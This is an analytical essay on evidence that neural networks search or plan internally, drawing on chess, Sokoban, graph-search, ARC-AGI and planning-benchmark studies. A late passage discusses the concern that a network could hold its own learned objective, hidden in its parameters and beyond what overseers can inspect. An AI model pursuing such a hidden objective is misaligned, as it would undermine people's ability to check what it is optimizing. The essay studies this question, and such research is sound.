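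Cruz also extended the look-ahead result from the third move to the fifth and seventh. A probe could predict the seventh move better than chance, but with low accuracy, and Cruz thinks this is near the network's limit. Some attention heads work the same way across moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 7, which suggests a reusable method. But different heads matter when a checkmate is near, and much depends on whether the players keep moving to the same square. Cruz says the experiments can't settle whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

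### Solutions found and then lost

A network can also look ahead correctly and play the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela would play if its calculation stopped after each layer. Leela solved many puzzles in a middle or late layer but not in its final output. Of the 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles they collected, 45.6 per cent had a solution that ends in checkmate.

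When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on these puzzles, the future moves were still there and still affected the output. But the late layers increasingly favoured safe play, and 87.3 per cent of the solutions involved a sacrifice. The researchers then shifted the activations in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the best version of this change solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved before.

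The same network also evaluates positions, and in 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles it rated the position after the right move higher than the position after the move it played. A program that compared those two ratings would have chosen correctly. Lin and colleagues found a similar failure in the newer network, which gave a move that delivered checkmate a probability of 28.8 per cent and another move 35.8 per cent. A hand-written search that looked one move ahead would always find that mate.

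Leela's last layer loses some brilliant moves in favor of safe ones, but it improves the network's play overall. In a tournament between versions of the network stopped at different layers, the version stopped just before the last layer was rated 1670, while the full network reached 2268. Look-ahead is one influence on Leela's moves, and heuristics can override it. This fits badly with Hubinger and colleagues' picture of an optimizer, in which one search chooses the output by one internal objective.

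Look-ahead in puzzles may also explain less of Leela's playing strength than the puzzle results suggest. Miłosz and colleagues gave a Leela network further training on puzzles alone. Its puzzle-solving improved more than any other version's, but its rating fell by about 260 points, so it should score only about 18 per cent against the original. Good play therefore depends a great deal on judging ordinary positions, and nobody has shown that Leela looks ahead much in those. The study also found that when the network failed a puzzle, the right move was its second choice 71 per cent of the time, so a search that checked only its top two moves would often be enough.

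### Plans in a Sokoban network

A Sokoban player can push boxes towards the marked squares but can't pull them back, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Each level also has its own layout, so planning helps. The networks in these studies learned by model-free reinforcement learning, which rewarded good play but didn't give them a planner, a model of the game or search results to copy. This makes them a better test of whether training produces planning by itself than networks that were given such help.

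Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that the network stores a plan that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead and affects them. Because the network is recurrent, it can keep computing as it moves. Its plan becomes longer and better over the first few steps of a level. The network often starts by walking in circles, which gives it more time to compute before it makes a push it can't undo. The researchers showed that its training rewards this.

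In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and other colleagues describe how such a network builds the plan. It has sets of numbers called path channels. Each channel is linked to a direction and has one value for every square of the board. A high value for a square in a "push right" channel means that when a box reaches that square, the player will push it right.

If a box stands on the third square of a corridor and its target is the sixth, the plan needs high values on the third, fourth and fifth squares of the "push right" channel. The network extends the plan forwards from the box and backwards from the target, using learned rules that carry a high value from one square to the next. Obstacles produce negative values, which block a route. The rules contain part of a transition model because they encode how each push moves a box. The method resembles bidirectional search,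 which finds routes by working from both ends, although the researchers call it only "planning-like".

It is less clear whether the network compares complete plans. A network can build a plan by extending it from both ends and stopping at obstacles, without ranking several plans. Wentworth's broad definition of search includes this kind of process, but Vendrov's narrow one may not. The network is certainly doing more than looking up responses in a list, because it works out a route for each new layout.

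Thomas Bush and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their 2025 study of planning in a Sokoban network. They trained probes to read, for each square, which way the network would later push a box. When they wrote different directions into the activations, the network's behaviour changed to match. This is stronger evidence than showing that performance falls when the plan is damaged, because the researchers could not have rewritten the plan and predicted the new behaviour without reading the plan correctly.

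Taufeeque and colleagues also extended their trained network to puzzles much larger than those it had trained on. This is the best evidence in any of these studies that internal planning carries over to unfamiliar problems. The path channels suggest an explanation. The rules that extend a plan act on neighbouring squares and are the same all over the board, so a longer corridor only needs more repetitions, which a recurrent network has time for. To show that planning is responsible, though, someone would have to compare this network with one that has the same design and is equally good on ordinary levels but doesn't plan.

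### Routes through graphs

Vendrov's example was a randomized maze, which can be drawn as a graph, a set of points with connections between some of them. Jenner and colleagues mention a small transformer, trained to find paths in branching trees, whose method other researchers had worked out. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), Abulhair Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers to find a path from a start to a goal in computer-generated graphs. They could generate as many graphs as they liked, so a shortage of examples couldn't explain a failure.

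The transformers learned to search when trained on suitable graphs. The researchers traced the calculation and found that it works at every point of the graph at once. The network keeps a set of the points reachable from each point, and each layer enlarges these sets by combining them, so the distance covered can double with each layer, as in the doubling method for mazes.

This is search in the broad sense, although it never lists routes and compares them, so a researcher looking only for a list of routes would have missed it.

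Larger graphs were harder for the transformers to learn, and adding parameters didn't solve the problem. The method needs only a few more layers for a much larger graph, so the limit seems to come from what training finds rather than what a transformer could represent. The results also depended on the choice of training graphs. In line with Vendrov's prediction, networks can learn to search where there is little else to learn, but the lack of regularities didn't make search easy to learn. These networks had to work out an answer at run time for every graph, as in Premise 3, and training still often failed to produce networks that could.

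### New goals and new rules

The Sokoban and graph networks can respond to some changes of goal within their own tasks. The Sokoban network receives the target squares as part of its input image and plans backwards from them, so moving a target should produce a different plan. The graph networks also receive the goal with each problem. However, neither accepts a different kind of goal. For example, the Sokoban network would need retraining to keep the boxes away from the marked squares.

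Leela is even less flexible. Its policy network outputs preferences among moves for winning a normal game of chess, and it has no input for a different goal. For the variant where players try to lose all their pieces, a programmer could adapt a hand-written tree search by changing the rules for legal moves and the scoring of positions, but Leela's policy network would presumably still favor moves that are good in normal chess. Its look-ahead also depends on heads that encode how knights, bishops and rooks move, so a small change to a piece's moves could make its predictions wrong. Cruz suggests testing the network on modified versions of chess, which would be a good way to find out how much of its method depends on the normal rules.

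The chess studies also don't compare networks that look ahead with equally strong networks that don't. The weaker Leela network failed the puzzles on which the stronger one used look-ahead, but Jenner and colleagues had selected puzzles that it failed, and the two networks also differed in size. Adding an external tree search to Leela improves its play, which shows that search helps a strong set of heuristics in chess, but not that the network needs to search internally.

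These experiments refute the view that trained networks can only store and combine direct responses. Networks can learn to look ahead through training, and in Sokoban they can do so without a search to copy. But learned look-ahead in one game is not general-purpose search. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found in Leela can compute where a rook will stand two moves from now, but it cannot represent constraints outside chess, such as a shop's closing time.

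## Language models on new problems, and search written out as text

Leela's look-ahead works only in chess, and the Sokoban and graph networks handle only their own puzzles. Language models learn to predict text on almost every subject and must respond to any kind of problem, so they provide a broader test of Premise 2, that heuristics work only near the cases they were tuned on in training. Many also write a long chain of thought before they answer, and parts of that text look like search.

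### Chollet's position

François Chollet, creator of the deep-learning library Keras, has argued for years that language models can't handle real novelty. In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he describes how a model collects millions of small text-processing programs while it learns to predict the next word. Given a prompt, the model retrieves and applies one or more of these programs. The collection doesn't change after training, and Chollet thinks the model can't combine the programs into a new one while it works on a problem. Its success on a problem would then depend on how familiar the problem is and hardly at all on how difficult it is.

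His examples are small changes to well-known puzzles. Knoop and Chollet (2024), in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, observe that the language models of the time could decode a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, but only for the shifts that are common in online examples. The models could also work out how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has N brothers and M sisters (M + 1), but failed when N and M were unusual. These failures support Premise 2, but they are weak evidence that search is needed. Adding one to M doesn't involve comparing alternatives, so a heuristic that covered more values of M would have solved the puzzle.

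Chollet's kaleidoscope hypothesis is that everything people meet is a recombination of a fairly small number of basic ideas. To that extent he agrees with the sceptics who expect heuristics to recombine, but he thinks trained networks can't recombine them at run time. To make this possible, he proposes program synthesis, which searches through possible programs for one that turns the example inputs into the example outputs. The number of possible programs grows very quickly with their length, so he wants a network to guide the search, much as intuition leaves a chess player with only a few moves to calculate.

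This is close to the argument in Premises 1 to 4, with "search" in the narrow sense, except that Chollet doesn't require the search to happen inside the network. An ordinary program could do the search, using the network to guide it.

### What an ARC task asks

In 2019 Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI, to test the ability he thought was missing. Each task shows three or four pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then gets a new input grid and two guesses at its exact output. In one task that Willison (2024) shows, the input has single blue squares and some rectangles, and the solver must draw a line between the blue squares and turn every rectangle it crosses blue. Each task has its own rule, and the rules use only ideas people have from childhood, such as counting and simple geometry.

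An ARC solver can't realistically guess the output directly, because a 10-by-10 grid with ten colours can be filled in 10^100 ways. But if it writes a candidate rule as a program, it can run the program on the examples and discard the rule if it fails. ARC tasks therefore allow a quick, exact test of candidates. Search in the narrow sense needs such a test, and many real problems, such as planning a party, don't have one.

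ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) kept the format but used rules that require longer chains of reasoning, and people needed about five minutes per task on average. ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) uses small turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to try actions to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. In Wentworth's terms, this adds information-gathering to planning. The ARC-AGI-3 score compares how many actions a player takes with how many people took, so it isn't simply the share of games won.

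### How the scores moved

Chollet writes that language models grew about 50,000-fold between 2019 and 2025, but their scores on ARC-AGI-1, the original test, rose only from 0 to around 10 per cent. He expects any reader of his book to score above 95 per cent. ARC Prize, the foundation he set up with Mike Knoop to run the tests, measured the later scores in this table on "semi-private" tasks, which it doesn't publish.

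| Test and harness | Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3, limited computation | December 2024 | 75.7% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3, 172 times as much computation | December 2024 | 87.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | May 2025 | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 90.4% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard | Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026, as rescored | 0.50% |
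| ARC-AGI-3, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard | Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, provider's | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness uses the model provider's own memory management, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarizes long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, though the two figures came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra scored 62.7.

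ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also compares Astra with about 500 members of the public. With the provider's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after models could win the games. The low counts show that Astra didn't win by trying actions in the game until something worked. If it considered alternatives, it must have done so mostly before it acted.

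ARC Prize concludes that Astra can build a causal model of an unfamiliar environment and achieve goals in it without instructions. But it doesn't call Astra a general intelligence, because the games are small and deterministic, with fixed goals.

Chollet's own view had already changed. In October 2024 he and Knoop thought that no existing approach could beat ARC, including o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length. He expected program search guided by a neural network to solve it within a few years. Two months later, after o3's results, he said the model showed a "novel task adaptation ability" that earlier GPT models had never shown. He now credits the progress to test-time adaptation, in which a system learns or searches while it works on the task. The Decoder reports that he includes "chain-of-thought synthesis", in which a model searches through possible reasoning steps in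 ordinary language.

With that addition, o3 confirms Chollet's view that solving new problems requires search. Otherwise, it counts against his prediction, because a language model made the breakthrough by writing text rather than searching through programs. Which interpretation is right depends on whether models actually search when they write.

### What produced the gains

Some of the systems that did well on ARC do search. Ryan Greenblatt had the language model GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each task and kept those that reproduced the examples. This scored 43 per cent. By Knoop and Chollet's account, GPT-4o answering directly scored about half as much as o1-preview, which got roughly 21 per cent. The same model did far better with search on the same kind of problem, but it also used far more computation, so the comparison doesn't settle how much the search itself contributed.

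Greenblatt also found that accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time he doubled the number of programs. Knoop and Chollet estimate that beating the test this way would take more than 100 million programs per task, or nearly 16 more doublings. Picking one program from 2,048 gives at most 11 bits of narrowing, and picking one from 100 million gives about 27. The rest of the narrowing has to come from the heuristics that propose the programs, so better proposals greatly reduce the amount of search needed.

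Search can also work without a neural network. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program that uses hand-written pattern-matchers to guide an evolutionary search. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, using about 30 seconds of processor time per task. Combined with a leading neural system, it reached 31.53 per cent on the hidden tasks of ARC Prize's competition. Here too, heuristics written by people narrowed the options before the search compared any.

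Candidate answers that are finished grids, unlike programs, can't be run on the examples. Johan Land's system for ARC-AGI-2 samples many candidate answers from language models and then has them judged. This is search in the narrow sense, organized by the software around the models, but the judging relies on what the models have learned. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) call the "refinement loop" the theme of that year. In such a loop, a system proposes a solution to one task, then repeatedly checks and revises it. The best competition entry, which had to run on limited hardware, reached 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

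Other systems adapt by learning. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half. The training data included the example pairs of all the tasks, even those it would be tested on, but not the test answers. The model scored 44 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Training searches through parameter settings, but there is no evidence that the resulting network compares candidates. The result is evidence that a system can meet Premise 3 by learning at run time.

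It is harder to tell what the extra computation did in o3 and its successors. Using 172 times as much computation cut o3's failure rate from 24.3 to 12.5 per cent. If all of that computation had gone into independent attempts, and the best attempt had always been chosen, it would have added at most 7.4 bits. Chollet compares the result to "cracking a code with a supercomputer", but OpenAI hasn't published how o3 used the computation.

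Memory accounts for part of the later gains on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's hidden reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind the moves, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once a conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized long conversations, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

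OpenAI had a stake in this result, but ARC Prize found a similar effect with Astra. In both cases only the model's access to its own earlier text changed, so its later moves depended on that text. But a player who forgets the rules after every turn will do badly with or without search, so the result is evidence that the model relied on memory but not that it compared plans.

Astra scored 96.7 per cent on the provider's harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none". If that setting removes the deliberation before each move, long deliberation contributes little once the model can keep what it has learned. Astra could still have planned in its notes or within its layers. It scored 35.2 per cent with the same setting on the standard harness, twice its score at "low" effort, so the settings may not correspond simply to how much it deliberates.

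### Practice on similar puzzles

Training on similar tasks could also have raised the scores. OpenAI trained o3 on the public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1, as Chollet acknowledged when he announced its result. ARC Prize published those tasks for training, so this was allowed, but it changes what the test shows. Vakde writes that every concept in the public evaluation tasks also appears in the training tasks. If so, a model trained on those tasks is being tested on new combinations of familiar concepts, which are less novel than unfamiliar concepts would be.

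Companies can also make their own practice material. In February 2026 Chollet wrote, in a post quoted on Hacker News, that scores on ARC-AGI-3 would "go up fast" if the large laboratories targeted it as they had targeted ARC-AGI-2. He expected models to saturate the test in about a year, and Astra came close within about six months of its release. Chollet and colleagues had warned that reasoning models were still limited by the knowledge in their training data, and that this produced new forms of benchmark contamination. A model can benefit from seeing many puzzles of the same style even if it has never seen a test item.

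Practice on similar games can't explain why Sol's score tripled when OpenAI changed only the harness, since the network had the same training both times. But it might explain why both Sol and Astra could play a puzzle game once they could remember it. OpenAI hasn't published what Astra trained on, so outsiders can't tell how much of its skill came from such games. If most of it did, the result mainly supports the sceptics, because it would show that heuristics learned from many practice games carry over to games with new rules.

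### Whether backtracking compares alternatives

Reasoning models often write that an approach isn't working and start another. This looks like search, but the network may reach its answer in some other way, and the text may only accompany it. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines why they failed. ARC Prize staff wrote a winning strategy for each game and had AI coding assistants compare the models' recorded reasoning with it. This comparison can show where the reasoning went wrong, but not whether the written reasoning determined the moves.

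To find out whether the backtracking a model writes affects its answer, researchers have to change the text. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) cut off a model's reasoning just before a chosen sentence, had the model write the rest again many times, and compared the final answers with those it gave when the sentence was included. Sentences that set out a plan or went back on an earlier step tended to have the largest effects, so at least some backtracking influences the answer. But a sentence such as "wait, let me check that" might help by making the model redo a calculation, which doesn't involve weighing alternatives.

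Puzzles with clear rules give better evidence that a model considers alternatives. In Countdown, a player combines several given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. In *Stream of Search*, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on written-out searches for Countdown solutions, including the dead ends. It was about 25 per cent more accurate than a model trained only on the correct solutions. The model writes down a combination, calculates the result, compares it with the target and tries another. This is search in the narrow sense, which the researchers had trained the model to do.

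Qin and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, came closer to a fair test by holding computation fixed. They compared models that backtrack within one long text with models that make several independent attempts and pick the best. Backtracking did worse on Countdown and better on Sudoku. They thought it did worse on Countdown partly because training on one fixed style of search had locked the model into a poor strategy, and partly because training it to write out every step had made it less likely to work things out without writing them down.

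The experiment shows that generating alternatives in text can be a worse use of computation than sampling separate answers. In Sudoku, an early wrong digit invalidates the steps that follow, so going back to that digit is presumably more useful than starting again. Both methods search, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen without search.

These studies show that a model can try, reject and replace candidate solutions in its text, and that this can affect its answer. Their puzzles let the model check each candidate exactly and stop at the first one that works. They leave open whether models compare several workable plans for a problem with no exact test, such as a wedding with a leaking boat.

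### Where the inside of a system ends

The argument's conclusion is that a system with broad abilities runs search internally. For a language model, "internal" could mean within the network's layers while it produces one word, within the chain of thought it writes and rereads, or within everything that runs on the provider's computers, including programs the model starts.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where the model can write and run code. Astra wrote programs to read the board, models of the games, planners and search algorithms. In a maze-like game with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and one for the patrols, and used another to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize describes a leading entry in the 2026 competition that likewise has a small model write and run Python as it plays.

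The search in these cases ran in ordinary software, and the objective was written in readable code. The network worked out the rules and chose a method. Many path-finding programs are in the training data, so recognizing a maze and writing a standard one may need no more search than recalling a formula for fitting a line to data. But adapting the program to moving patrols takes more than recall, and nobody has shown how Astra did it.

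| Where the search runs | Example | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Software that people wrote around a model | Greenblatt's 2,048 programs | Search adds to a fixed network's success on new problems; the network only proposes |
| Software that the model writes | Astra's route-finder | The whole system searches, and can redirect the search by rewriting it |
| Text that the model rereads | Backtracking in Countdown and Sudoku | A network applied repeatedly can search in the narrow sense |
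| The layers, in one pass | Leela's look-ahead in chess | A network can do a small search for one game |

All four rows are compatible with Premise 3, since each system works out its answer at run time. If "internal" includes the text or the software, the argument's conclusion looks right for many of the strongest systems. If it means the layers alone, the ARC results provide little evidence about the conclusion, because ARC Prize didn't look inside the networks it tested. Writing out steps also makes search easier, because a model that rereads its own steps can do more sequential computation than its layers allow in a single pass.

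Astra's notes are easier to interpret than its layers, and they show a world model more clearly than a search. On the standard harness, it devised its own compact notation for each game. One note recorded the lengths of several mechanisms, and another listed changes to two of them in order: extend the first, retract the second, then shorten the first. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 had also translated games into algebraic notation. The notes that ARC Prize published contain the rules and a single plan, so they don't show whether Astra compared that plan with others or built it one constraint at a time, as Wentworth's shopper does. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, welcomes the notes as the symbolic world models he has long argued for, but says nobody yet knows how robust the ability is or much about how the system works.

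Where the search happens matters for the worry that a network could have its own objective. When a program does the search, people can inspect the standard it uses to choose. In a chain of thought, they can read the candidates if the provider shows them, but the network's learned parameters determine which one looks better. On the provider's harness, Astra's reasoning passes from move to move in a form that ARC Prize can't read. Writing the search out as text therefore makes the candidates visible at best, and leaves the objective in the learned parameters, where Hubinger and colleagues feared it would be.

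### Planning with the names changed

ARC uses unfamiliar rules, but a test can also disguise familiar ones. In Blocksworld, a long-standing test problem in AI, a hand moves one block at a time to turn a starting arrangement into a required one. A disguised version keeps the rules but changes the words, so that "pick up" becomes "attack" and a block that sits on another "craves" it. The instructions still state what each action requires and what it does. A planning program that works from the stated rules does equally well on both versions, while a system that relies on memorized examples of stacking blocks does worse on the disguised one.

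Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, gave both versions to language models. The best ordinary model solved about 63 per cent of the normal problems, but no ordinary model solved 5 per cent of the disguised ones. These results fit Chollet's description well. The reasoning model o1-preview solved 97.8 per cent of the normal problems and 52.8 per cent of the disguised ones. It had evidently gained some ability that works without familiar words, though its score still fell by almost half when the words changed.

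Corrêa and colleagues (*The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, 2025) used harder problems from an international planning competition. They gave the models the formal description of each problem and asked for a complete plan. GPT-5 solved about as many of the normal problems as LAMA, a planning program that works by search. When they disguised the names in the problems, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 all did worse, but the drop was smaller than earlier studies had found. Developers have since released several generations of stronger models, so the drop may have shrunk further.

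Contamination is a weaker explanation for success on the disguised problems than for success on ARC, at least when the new names are random, because a model can't have memorized a plan in words it has never seen together. It could, however, have learned a useful heuristic of translating such problems back into ordinary ones. The published disguised version of Blocksworld has also been online long enough to appear in training data.

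A model could be searching and still do worse when the names change, because its heuristics would no longer guide the search and it would have to consider more options or stop early. People would presumably also find it harder to plan if the relation between objects were called "craves". The size of the drop is better evidence of how much a model relies on familiar associations than of whether it searches. GPT-5 relied on them for some, but not most, of its success on these problems.

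### Problems nobody has solved

Open mathematical problems partly avoid contamination, since the training data shouldn't contain their solutions. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra on 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to a Hacker News comment quoting Epoch, Astra solved two in the fixed-budget run, one with a proof and one with a counterexample. It solved five over all attempts.

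These results bear on Millidge's argument that a system trained on solved examples can't go far beyond them. A proof that no person had found isn't a copy of anyone's solution, but it may be a new combination of known techniques, as much human mathematics is, and an overlooked paper may already contain the key step. Still, a model that could only retrieve stored programs would be unlikely to solve even two such problems, so the results count against Chollet's older description of language models. They count less against his current description, in which reasoning models search.

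The two solutions in the fixed-budget run, a counterexample and a proof, suit search to different degrees. A counterexample is an object that breaks a conjectured rule, and a solver can often find one by quickly testing candidates. Finding a proof can also involve trying approaches and dropping those that fail, but a solver usually needs a good deal of learned judgement to tell how promising half a proof is. The counts don't show which method Astra used for either. Astra found the three further solutions when given more attempts. Keeping the attempt that succeeds is itself a search in the narrow sense, but whoever runs the model and checks the results carries it out.

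A model that does well on open problems can still do badly on unfamiliar games. OpenAI's staff credit GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines, although the model had scored 7.8 per cent on the games in ARC-AGI-3. Mathematicians have written a great deal that is relevant to a conjecture, and a model can reread its own work on it. In the games, Sol had no instructions and lost its earlier reasoning after every move. Even a simple game can be new to a player who doesn't yet know what its buttons do, whereas the concepts in an unsolved conjecture can all be familiar.
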